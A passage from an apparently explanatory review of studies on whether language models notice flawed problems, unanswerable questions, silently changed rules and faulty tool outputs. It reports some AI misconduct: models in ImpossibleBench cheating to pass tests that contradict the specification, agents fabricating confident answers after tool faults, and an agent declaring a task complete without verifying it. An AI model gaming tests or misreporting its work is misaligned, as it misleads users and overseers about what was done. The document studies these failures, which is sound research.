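| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejections of flawed problems rose to nearly 100%, but three of the models solved fewer sound problems. Wrongly rejecting sound problems explains only some of this loss. Opus 4.8 solved five fewer but wrongly rejected only two, and Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer but rejected none. The remaining losses were wrong or missing answers, and differences this small may be partly chance. The new status clearly improved Opus 5's results, but Sonnet 5.5, which had already rejected nearly every flawed problem, lost more than it gained.

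The new format probably did more than let the models label flaws they had already found. In the earlier run, Opus 4.8 had stated the flaw in only 8 of its 23 misses, so a new label alone should have added about 8 rejections, but the new format added 21. Being asked for a type of defect may have led the model to look for one. In a smaller test with nine pairs and five models, the new status and an instruction to check the problem first each produced 43 rejections out of 45 when used alone, compared with 18 for the same models in an earlier run with neither.

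A warning can make a model less accurate if the model doesn't need it. GPT-5.5 rejected all nine of these flawed problems without any help. When Yang and Wang added both the instruction and the new status, it still rejected all nine, but it got only four pairs fully right, down from seven.

### Longer reasoning and stronger models

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, but research has found that this often doesn't help them catch a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions that had unknown answers, left out necessary details, or rested on false premises or outdated information. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects used in that training. Larger models were little better than smaller ones.

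*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan et al., 2025) examines what reasoning models write when a question lacks a necessary premise. Their replies were two to four times as long as those to complete questions, but the extra text didn't help them identify the gap. The models often noticed it early, then went back over the question and tried to guess what the user had meant. Non-reasoning models gave shorter replies and identified the missing premise quickly.

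This resembles the pupils' contract, since a model that treats the question as answerable will try to work out a missing premise. GPT-5-mini did much the same with Kim and Jung's party question when it treated a better-known version as the intended one.

Yang and Wang's results look more encouraging, but the studies aren't directly comparable. The models in the 2025 studies are all out of date. The problems also differ, because a flawed mechanics problem contains a contradiction that a good enough calculation will expose, while no calculation can show that a question's answer is unknown. Longer reasoning may therefore help with contradictions but do little for other gaps. Testing this would require running the same model with short and long reasoning on both kinds of problem.

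They would also need to separate what a model notices from what it reports. If a model notices in its first paragraph that a premise is missing but answers anyway, more reasoning can't help it notice the problem, because it already has. Fan and colleagues found this kind of hesitation in 2025, and the 11 repaired mechanics problems show that it still occurred in late 2026.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks in which the tests contradict the written specification. No program can satisfy both, so a model can pass the tests only by cheating, and the right response is to report the conflict. The leading models of the time cheated frequently, and stronger ones generally did so more often.

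The stronger models weren't necessarily worse at noticing the contradiction. A model might notice it but decide that passing the tests matters most, or it might never compare the tests with the specification, and a passed test looks the same either way. The incentives also differ from those in the mechanics problems, because a coding agent can see whether its program passes and a pass looks like success, while the mechanics models got no such signal. A more capable agent is also better at making an impossible test pass, so a higher rate of cheating may partly reflect greater skill.

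### Reading "unanswerable" from inside a model

All this evidence comes from what models write. Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Without changing the model, they can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to predict something about the input, such as whether a question has an answer.

One simple probe averages the activations for unanswerable questions and subtracts the average for answerable ones. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how far its activations lie along it. Suppose each question has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for unanswerable questions and (1, 1) for answerable ones. The direction is (2, 0), so a new question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. The unanswerable average scores 6 and the answerable average scores 2, so the new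 question's score is closer to that of the unanswerable group.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, used probes to test whether models represent a question as unanswerable even when they answer it. The questions were about a supplied passage, and probes trained on one set of questions also worked on another. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, similarly found that reasoning models' activations distinguished solvable math problems from unsolvable ones, but that the models often failed to abstain.

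*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. It uses six open-weight models and three kinds of unanswerable question: mathematics problems that lack a quantity, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and questions with no known answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. Its measure is the chance that a probe scores a random unanswerable question higher than a random answerable one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

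| Trained on | Tested on | Score, across models |
|---|---|---|
| One set of questions | The same set, with new questions | 0.94–0.98 on average |
| One set of mathematics problems | Another set of mathematics problems | 0.77–0.97 |
| One set of questions about passages | Another set of questions about passages | 0.77–0.90 |
| Questions nobody can answer | Mathematics problems with missing information | 0.46–0.57 |

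The probes carried over well between questions that were unanswerable for the same reason. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether the gap in the last row means that models represent "nobody knows" differently from "the problem doesn't say". Wording could also explain it, because questions nobody can answer use different words from ordinary ones, and a classifier given only which words appeared scored 0.94 on them. When they removed the part of the activations that the words could predict, the gap narrowed or disappeared in several models.

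Word choice can't fully explain the probes' results. In one set, each question appeared twice, once with the passage it needed and once with a very similar passage that lacked the answer. The word-based classifier scored 0.48 on this set, and the probes scored far higher.

Results were less impressive for conversations. Kamiński and colleagues revealed the facts of a task one message at a time and asked when the model had enough to answer. Probes trained on single questions usually signalled "enough" one or two messages too early. Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but a classifier given only the words of the user's messages scored 0.91. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found anything beyond what can be predicted from the words alone.

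The researchers also used a probe to make the model abstain when its score was high. This raised the rate of correct behavior by 15 to 21 percentage points, but a one-line instruction to abstain worked better. The main difficulty was choosing the cutoff score. In the two models they examined most closely, a cutoff learned from other kinds of question blocked nearly every mathematics problem, including the sound ones, but no questions about passages.

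### What a probe proves about noticing

A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples can tell from the activations whether a question is answerable, but not that the model uses that information. The probe may also be detecting something that tends to accompany unanswerable questions, such as unusual wording.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi and colleagues (2025) calculated several candidate directions, added each to a model's activations and kept the one that most usefully changed how likely the model was to abstain. Adding or removing that direction then controlled whether the model abstained. The direction also helped them identify unanswerable questions in several datasets. But they had chosen it for its effect on abstaining, so it may partly represent the model's tendency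 to decline rather than its recognition that the answer is missing. Kamiński and colleagues didn't test whether changing the activations along their probes' directions would change the models' answers.

If a model writes that a gauge reading contradicts the mechanics and then reports "solved", its reply already shows that it found the flaw. Probing a model's activations would be more useful for replies that never mention the flaw, like most of Haiku 4.5's. Outside researchers can't do this for Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. The only open-weight model among the 14, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the 30 sound problems, so it would be hard to tell whether it failed to notice the flaws or couldn't do the mechanics.

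## Puzzles and games whose rules change

The pupils who calculated the captain's age had done school exercises for years, but a few minutes of practice can create a similar habit. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins described an experiment in which people learned a method for solving one kind of puzzle, then were given puzzles that had a simpler solution or that the method couldn't solve.

### Luchins's water jars

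Participants had three jars, A, B and C, and had to measure out a given amount of water. In the practice problems, the answer was always to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice. Luchins then added problems that participants could also solve by filling A and pouring off enough to fill C, and one that they could solve only that way.

| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C | A − C |
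|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Both methods work | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Practised method fails | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

According to the figures textbooks usually give, 83% of the people who had practised the long method used it on the first problems that had a shortcut, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had not practised. On the problem where the long method fails, 64% of the practised group found no solution, compared with 5% of the other group. When Luchins had people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the shortcut problems, the warning helped somewhat, but more than half still used the long method.

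Someone who uses the long method to get 20 units still gets the right amount, and reusing a method that works can be sensible. On the last problem, the long method leaves 42 units instead of 25, so anyone who tries it can see that it has failed, but they find it hard to think of another approach.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, using 12 short equations. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, a solver can cancel the sevens and add 5 and 9, but 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? takes more arithmetic. When the models saw the longer problems first, their accuracy on the shortcut problems stayed the same or rose in five of six comparisons. It should have fallen if the models formed habits as Luchins's participants did.

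This is very weak evidence, because each score rests on six equations and three of the 12 answers in the printed key are wrong, two of them for shortcut equations. For 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, for example, the key gives 15 instead of 16. If the researchers marked replies against this key, a model that solved every equation correctly would score 4 out of 6 on the shortcut equations and 5 out of 6 on the others. GPT-4o got those same scores when it wrote out its reasoning, so it may have made no mistakes.

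### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

A model can also carry over a habit from training. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes a condition in well-known puzzles and competition problems so that the usual solution no longer applies. Fibonacci's rabbits, for example, is a medieval puzzle about counting rabbits as each pair keeps producing new pairs. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number never grows. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporary infertility and went back to the usual growing sequence. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and a model treated the statement as a typing error.

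The puzzles state the new condition openly, but nothing in them indicates that the familiar solution no longer works. Jang and colleagues had another language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each reply reflected the changed condition, and they scored the final answer separately. The table gives their results from May 2025 on 80 altered puzzles, comparing each model with a version that reasons at length before answering.

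| Model without → with long reasoning | Took in the condition | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% → 96% | 68% → 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% → 97% | 65% → 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% → 80% | 73% → 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 80% → 97% | 54% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 94% | 66% → 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 73% → 98% | 30% → 38% |

Reasoning made both Qwen3 models better at noticing the rule change and much worse at acting on it. But it made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and QwQ-32B did somewhat better than the model it was built on.

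Jang and colleagues also compared the wording of each paragraph in a reply with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one. Accuracy held up until about 40% of a reply's paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In replies that ended with a wrong answer, this share grew during the reasoning, so the models seem to have started reasonably and then drifted back to the familiar problem.

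On 34 altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy from 30% to 51%. But the same limit lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%. Telling the model that the problem contained no misprints and should be followed as written raised accuracy on the altered problems to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording, and barely changed accuracy on the originals.

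That remedy suggests that some of the failures came from treating the question as unreliable, much as GPT-5-mini took a better-known version of the party question to be the intended one.

### Why card-sorting studies disagree

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, the player matches each card to one of four reference cards. Each card shows one to four copies of a shape in a single colour, and the correct match depends on colour, shape or number. The player isn't told which of these applies, only whether each match is right or wrong. After a run of correct matches, often ten, the rule changes without notice.

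Even a perfect player will usually make a mistake after each rule change, because the first sign of the change is being told "wrong" for a match that used to be right. Two possible rules then remain, and the player may make another mistake by trying the wrong one. If a player keeps using the old rule after the first "wrong", psychologists call the resulting mistakes perseverative errors.

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) found that language models could match or beat people, while *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that models were far behind. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) later tested newer models on harder versions of the task.

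| | Hao and colleagues | de Langis and colleagues | Haznitrama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Six open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families | Ten, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Notice of changes | None when the rule changes | Instructions say the rule will change, but not when | None when the rule changes |
| Feedback | Right or wrong after each card | Right or wrong after each card | Right or wrong after each card |
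| Written reasoning | With and without | Without | With |
| Result | Human level with reasoning, near zero without | 27–44% correct, against 70–80% for people | Best models in the human range on text |

The disagreement is most likely due to whether the models reasoned before answering. When Hao and colleagues described the cards in text and asked for an immediate answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed an average of 0.5 runs of ten correct matches in 64 cards. When it reasoned first, it completed 5.0, compared with 4.7 for people. GPT-4o rose from 0.3 to 4.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.4 to 4.8. The warning can't explain the disagreement, because the models that received it did badly, and the feedback can't either, because it was the same in all three studies.

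The poor scores are therefore weak evidence about flexibility. A model that averages half a run has usually failed to master even the first rule, so it has nothing to unlearn when the rule changes. The models de Langis and colleagues tested didn't get more accurate the longer a rule stayed in force, and a player who sorted by colour throughout would have got about a third of the cards right. The researchers deliberately ruled out written reasoning because people taking the test are asked for quick answers. This makes the comparison with people fairer in one way, but the results don't show what a model would do in ordinary use. Their models were also weaker, so reasoning might not have helped them as much.

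Hao and colleagues also helped their models by stating in the prompt that the rule would be colour, shape or number, and never a combination. When they no longer ruled out combinations, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average fell from 4.8 runs to 2.6, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. A complete list of possible rules makes it much easier to find the new one, and someone whose data supplier has changed a file format rarely gets such a list.

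The models may also have known the test from their training data. Hao and colleagues checked this by replacing the cards with alien planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results were similar, so the models hadn't simply memorised the usual cards, although they could still have recognised the structure of a famous test.

Haznitrama and colleagues made the game harder by adding background colour as a fourth possible rule and using cards that fit several rules at once. They also showed the cards as images. In their March 2026 results, the best models matched the 11 human players on text, but many did worse on images. Most of the weaker models' mistakes on images came after they had found the right rule, when they stopped following it or returned to one that the feedback had eliminated. Misreading the images may be part of the reason, since a model that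 miscounts the shapes on a card can be marked wrong despite applying the right rule, and then conclude that the rule has changed.

Automatic notes that restated the model's current guess and the latest feedback seemed to help most on the hard image version, though the evidence was borderline.

### Naming the step at which a rule changed

AutumnBench, a test introduced by Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, lacks the immediate feedback on every failure that a card sorter gets. It has 43 small worlds made of coloured squares, such as simple games and simulations of growing plants. The player has no goal or score, and finds out how each world works by clicking on squares, pressing arrow keys, waiting, or resetting the world to its starting state.

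In the change-detection task, the player then enters a copy of the world that behaves normally until one of its rules changes. The player must press a button when they notice the change and pick the first frame that shows it. The player knows from the instructions that a change is coming, so the task doesn't test whether they would suspect one without being told.

Naming the right step, or the one just before it, earns 1 point. Any earlier step earns nothing, which discourages guessing. Late answers lose credit gradually. If the change happens at step 20, naming step 40 earns about 0.7, and an extremely late answer earns about 0.2.

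People did far better than the five models in the original test, which were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. Across change detection and two other tasks, predicting hidden squares and reaching a target pattern, people scored 90.2% and the best model, o3, scored 27.5%. The test had 517 human participants, many of whom made little effort, so the researchers used the 80th-percentile score on each problem. This makes the human figure flattering, because it compares a model's single attempt with a good human one.

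Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been superseded too. It scored 39.9% overall but only 19.8% on change detection, its worst task. Since moderately late answers still earn a lot of credit, Opus 4.6 must often have answered too early, extremely late or not at all. In some worlds it may never have seen a change, because the new rule takes effect only when the player does something specific. A program that acted at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps about 80% of the time on average, but never in two of the worlds.

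People and models also explored differently. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% for each of the original five models. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, while models mostly did something else.

A player can check whether a rule has changed by repeating the same actions from the same starting point. If a click that used to turn a square red now turns it blue, either the rule has changed or the world has some randomness, and a few more repeats can usually show which. A player who tries something new each time can't make this comparison. Warrier and colleagues note that they haven't shown that resets cause the better scores. To test this, they could require models to reset and repeat their actions, then see whether the models detect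 more changes.

Warrier and colleagues also found that models often kept using the rules they had inferred while exploring, even after recognising that new observations contradicted them. This happened mainly when the models had to predict hidden squares. The world doesn't change in that task, so a contradiction means that the model's rule was wrong from the start. It is still another case of recognising a mismatch without revising the approach. The finding is based on reading the models' reasoning, and the researchers don't report how often it happened.

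Newer models have also struggled in a game with more kinds of change, but that result is harder to interpret. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, had models collect keys on a grid while hazards spread, moves sometimes failed and conditions shifted every 25 steps. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash finished between 22% and 50% of the games, depending on the model and grid size. The log could include a notice that the environment had shifted, so the shift wasn't silent. And because so many things went wrong at once, we can't tell from the scores which of them the models failed to handle.

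### A stated rule that models don't apply

In card sorting and AutumnBench, the player has to discover the new rule. A player might also know a rule but fail to use it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested this by stating a rule that overturns the very common assumption that looking something up does no harm.

The model plays an agent that can read some records and then travel back in time once to change the past. Under the special rule, the agent can't change any fact it has read. In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that people forget to load onto the van 7 times in 10. The agent can go back and load it, but it also needs to read a notice to find out which gate the troupe should go to. The best plan is to read the notice, go back and load the head, which always works. A photo taken after the van left would show whether the head was loaded. Looking at the photo first cuts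 the chance of success from 100% to 30%, because there is a 70% chance that it will show the head still in the hall, and the agent could then no longer load it.

Zhang wrote 30 stories with a trap like this photo and ran each 12 times per model in late November 2026. The table shows how often the models read the trap record.

| Model | Reading is harmless | Reading fixes the fact | The same, with a note on what each record fixes |
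|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% |

Only DeepSeek Flash reliably avoided the trap without help. Sonnet 5.5 read the record more often when reading it did harm, and the reason isn't clear from its replies. They mostly describe the record as a way to find out which change to make, which would be good reasoning under the ordinary rule.

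Haiku, Luna and Sonnet understood the special rule. After reading a trap record that ruled out the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change. Sonnet attempted it about two times in five, but nearly always predicted that it would fail. In one story, Haiku calculated that it had a 60% chance of success if it travelled at once, and that reading a photo first might make success impossible. It read the photo anyway, which lowered its chance to 30%.

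Reminders give the clearest evidence that the models knew the rule but failed to apply it. Zhang added one sentence to the rule: "reading a record can make some changes impossible". This removed about a third of Luna's trap reads and half of Haiku's and Sonnet's. Putting the same reminder under every record cut the rates to 6% for Luna, 3% for Haiku and 1% for Sonnet. That worked as well as naming what each record fixed, even though the reminder also appeared under harmless records, so the models must have worked out for themselves which to avoid. They also kept reading the records they needed, so the reminder hadn't just made them wary of reading.

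GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, didn't benefit from any of the reminders. It often failed to give a valid answer even under the ordinary rule, so the changed rule wasn't its only problem.

The percentages depend on the wording. When Zhang rephrased the special rule without changing its meaning, Sonnet's rate of trap reads rose by another 21 percentage points and Luna's fell. The stories are artificial, and Zhang drafted them with Claude Opus 5.5, which is from the same family as two of the models tested. Zhang suggests that putting a warning in each tool's description might work better than stating it once in the agent's general instructions. The study didn't test this, and Zhang cites another benchmark in which such hints had no measurable effect.

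## Software and tools that change without an error message

Software updates can change rules that an agent relies on without producing an error. GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, publishes a program that lets agents use the site. An agent can create a repository, or project folder, by sending only a name. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that version 1.3.0 of this program makes the new repository public, while version 1.4.0 accepts the same request and makes it private. An agent that expects the newer behaviour but reaches a server still running the older version will publish code it meant to keep private.

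Researchers rarely catch such changes as they happen, so they mostly create their own. In a fault-injection experiment, they change or break one part of a working system and watch how the agent handles it.

### Breaking what a successful run relied on

Most random changes to a computer wouldn't affect a given task, so Singh and colleagues built AGNI, a program that starts from successful runs and looks for something they depended on. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times. If at least one attempt passes, GPT-5.5 reads all eight and lists the assumptions behind them, such as which files exist, which commands are available, what the agent may do and how the system will respond. For each assumption, it also records evidence that the attempts depended on it and what a solver would have to notice if it were false.

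One task asks for an archive that contains exactly two files, app.log and error.log. Successful runs assumed that tar, the usual command for making archives, would store the filenames as given. AGNI added a setting that makes tar put "raw/" in front of each name. It did not change the instructions or the grading tests, and it wrote a new solution that works with that setting.

AGNI keeps an altered task only if

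- the new solution passes the tests,
- the old solution fails them,
- GPT-5.5 passes at least one of eight fresh attempts without being told of the change, and
- every passing attempt deals with the change, with no sign of cheating in any attempt.

These checks remove changes that make a task impossible or make no difference. The table shows success rates on the original and altered versions of three sets of tasks, 345 pairs in all, from September 2026.

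| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
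| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

Success on the original tasks doesn't reliably predict how well a model adapts. On the Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the originals but more than 12 points worse on the altered versions.

To find out how much of the loss came from not knowing about the change, Singh and colleagues added a description of it to the instructions, with no advice on how to respond. On Endless Terminals, this recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. The rest of the loss shows that agents can struggle to find another method even when they know what has changed.

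Failing to notice the change may account for less than 72% of the loss, because the description also tells the agent the cause, which some agents fail to find on their own. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised changes about equally often. They differed mainly in diagnosis, with GPT-5.5 diagnosing the change in 78.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 55.3%. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

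These totals include both breaks that raise an error and silent ones, and some of the silent ones raise an error once the agent runs the right test. In one task, the agent had to build a login service, and AGNI added a setting that made the finished program look for a missing file when it started. In one run, GPT-5.5 launched the program, read the error and fixed the problem. In another, it checked that the program file existed and declared the task complete, and the service failed all ten tests.

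In one task, Kimi-2.6 had to restore a lost update to a biography using Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Git had a saved instruction to keep the old text and reported the conflict as resolved. In one run, Kimi-2.6 read the file and recognised that it still contained the old biography, but accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved.

GPT-5.5 built the tasks, filtered them and judged the runs, which could bias the results. The changes target GPT-5.5's own habits, which could lower its scores, but AGNI also discarded any task that GPT-5.5 never solved, which could raise them. The other models mostly relied on the same things, since at least 90.7% of their runs on each set used the part that AGNI altered.

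### Errors with and without a message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared loud and silent faults. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. The program that connected them to their tools introduced one fault partway through each task and then behaved normally. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, were Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, each in a version that reasons at length and one that doesn't.

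Three of the faults produced an error message. A tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected a request because one of its inputs seemed to have a new name. The fourth fault produced no error message. The tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

Another language model read each agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether the task ended with the same files, bookings and other records as a run without a fault.

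| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same end state as a normal run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value in the right format | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

The three loud faults call for different responses, but agents detected them at almost the same rate. They detected the silent fault in 58.8% of cases, a rate over 30 points lower. Even that probably overstates their ability, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked properly. If they report problems at that rate regardless of the result, they actually recognised the wrong value in about (58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) = 44% of cases. The same correction gives 88% for the loud faults.

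Wrong values can do more harm than the recovery figures indicate. If an agent reads a false account balance and passes it on to the user, the account itself is unchanged, so the run counts as recovered under Kraishan's measure. The measure is also noisy, since two normal runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

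The reasoning versions treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning versions, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both recovered about equally often. The gap in treating faults as problems may partly reflect what the models wrote, because an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it was counted as having missed it. The gap was also clear mainly for Qwen3, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

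In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (July 2026) found a similar split with different faults. They ran five agents, built on Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, through ten scenarios for each type of fault. On average, the agents properly handled 8.6 of the ten timeouts and 9.4 of the ten error responses, but only 5.0 of the ten cases with outdated data and 4.2 of the ten in which a tool returned an empty result.

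In one scenario, the user asks for the most recent population of India, and the tool returns 1.21 billion from the 2011 census. The tool's reply includes the year, so the agent can tell that the figure is out of date, but three of the five agents presented it as current.

Retrying fixes some faults but not others. When Mazumder and Lia made the Llama agent retry failed requests, the number of timeouts it handled rose from three of ten to all ten. It still handled only three or four of the cases with outdated data, because the tool reported no failure and so nothing triggered a retry.

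An agent may give a false report even when a tool returns an error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on real operating-system faults, including refused permissions, locked databases and truncated query results. Agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and 6% to 26% of the runs with faults ended in a confident, made-up answer. The fabrication began when an agent first saw faulty data and accepted it, before any retry. Having a second model check the agent's work against the tools' outputs reduced these fabrications.

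### Wrong values in shopping workflows

Kraishan altered values largely by formula, so some were easy to doubt, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose wrong values that would look reasonable in a working business. They started from nine workflows that an internet company uses for tasks such as recommending products and suggesting topics for live video.

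In their example, a user mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based tokens for fans. A tool that summarises users' interests should return "local sports". After an update that gives too much weight to one word, it returns "blockchain", which is wrong for this user but would be a valid interest for someone else.

The researchers prepared three versions of each of 167 cases. In each version, the agent takes over from the same recorded history, except that it contains either the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure. Agents that run freely from the start reach the fault at different points or never reach it, and using a recorded history avoids this problem. The agent can still recover, because the original tool gives the right answer if the agent calls it again.

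The ten models completed 71.6% to 82.7% of the tasks when the value was correct, 50.7% to 56.4% after an obvious failure, and 27.7% to 40.3% after a silent error. Claude Opus 4.8 did best under silent errors, though it fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. GPT-5.5 fell from 71.6% to 36.3%. Newer versions of both have since come out.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents noticed 20.8% to 33.6% of silent errors and 46.8% to 59.4% of obvious ones. Kraishan's figure for silent errors was much higher, at 58.8%, but the two studies' percentages aren't comparable because Zhang and colleagues count an error as noticed only if the agent identifies it and acts on it. Both studies found a large gap between the detection of obvious and silent errors.

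| Type of wrong value | Noticed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 9.9% | 14.0% |
| Neighbouring category | 12.1% | 19.9% |
| Number from a neighbouring range | 34.2% | 22.4% |
| Similar wording with a different business meaning | 23.1% | 30.7% |
| Wrong detail about a user or other subject | 26.8% | 47.9% |
| Similar but incorrect item or person | 25.8% | 50.7% |

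Agents had the most trouble noticing wrong categories. An agent can tell that "Blockchain" is wrong only if it connects that category with what the user watches. Wrong numbers were the easiest to notice, yet agents completed few of the tasks involving them, so noticing an error isn't enough to fix it.

The next step is to query the original tool again. Agents that noticed an error and did this completed 65.5% of their tasks, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed but didn't. Across all ten models, agents went back to the source in only 147 runs. They got the correct value in 87 of these, and in the other 60 they got neither the correct value nor the original wrong one. Some agents then mishandled a good result. For example, one merged two groups of topics when it was supposed to choose between them.

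Zhang and colleagues also tried telling agents to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to consider checking it before use. All three models noticed more errors and went back to the source more often, but task completion rose only slightly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. In Kraishan's experiment, an instruction to check each result had no measurable effect even on noticing errors.

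It's hard to say how many of the silent errors an agent should have caught. If a tool reports an average viewing time of 77 seconds instead of 64, the recorded history may contain nothing that contradicts it. An agent could query the tool again, but it would have to do so for every ordinary number, which takes time and money. The main results also don't include how often agents questioned correct values, so it isn't clear whether the better models were better at telling wrong values from correct ones or just questioned more values.

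### Learning what normal output looks like

A separate program can check tool outputs instead of the agent. Faults that produce an error message are easy for such programs to catch too. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a test of fault detection from system logs, rates a tool that returns an error as easy to identify because the log records an error status. To catch silent faults, the program needs some information about what the output should have been.

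Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derive rules for each tool from earlier runs in which nothing went wrong. Their program records which fields always appear and what type of value each one holds. It then looks for further regularities and adopts one as a rule only if it holds in every example.

| Rule | Examples needed | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A field repeats part of the request | 2 | The reply is about a different flight |
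| A number is always positive | 3 | A price of −40 |
| A field has at most eight known values | 4 | A currency code never seen before |
| Two numbers follow a straight-line formula | 4, with at least 3 different values | A total that doesn't fit the quantity |
| One date never comes before another | 2 | A return before the departure |

Suppose a hotel tool has quoted totals of 110, 210, 310 and 210 for stays of one, two, three and two nights. Every total equals 100 times the number of nights plus 10, so the program adopts that formula. If the tool later quotes 130 for three nights, the program flags it. If the tool quotes 310 for three nights at the wrong hotel, the program misses the error because the total still fits the formula. If a hotel with a different nightly rate joins the system, the program raises a false alarm because its formula was true only of the earlier quotes.

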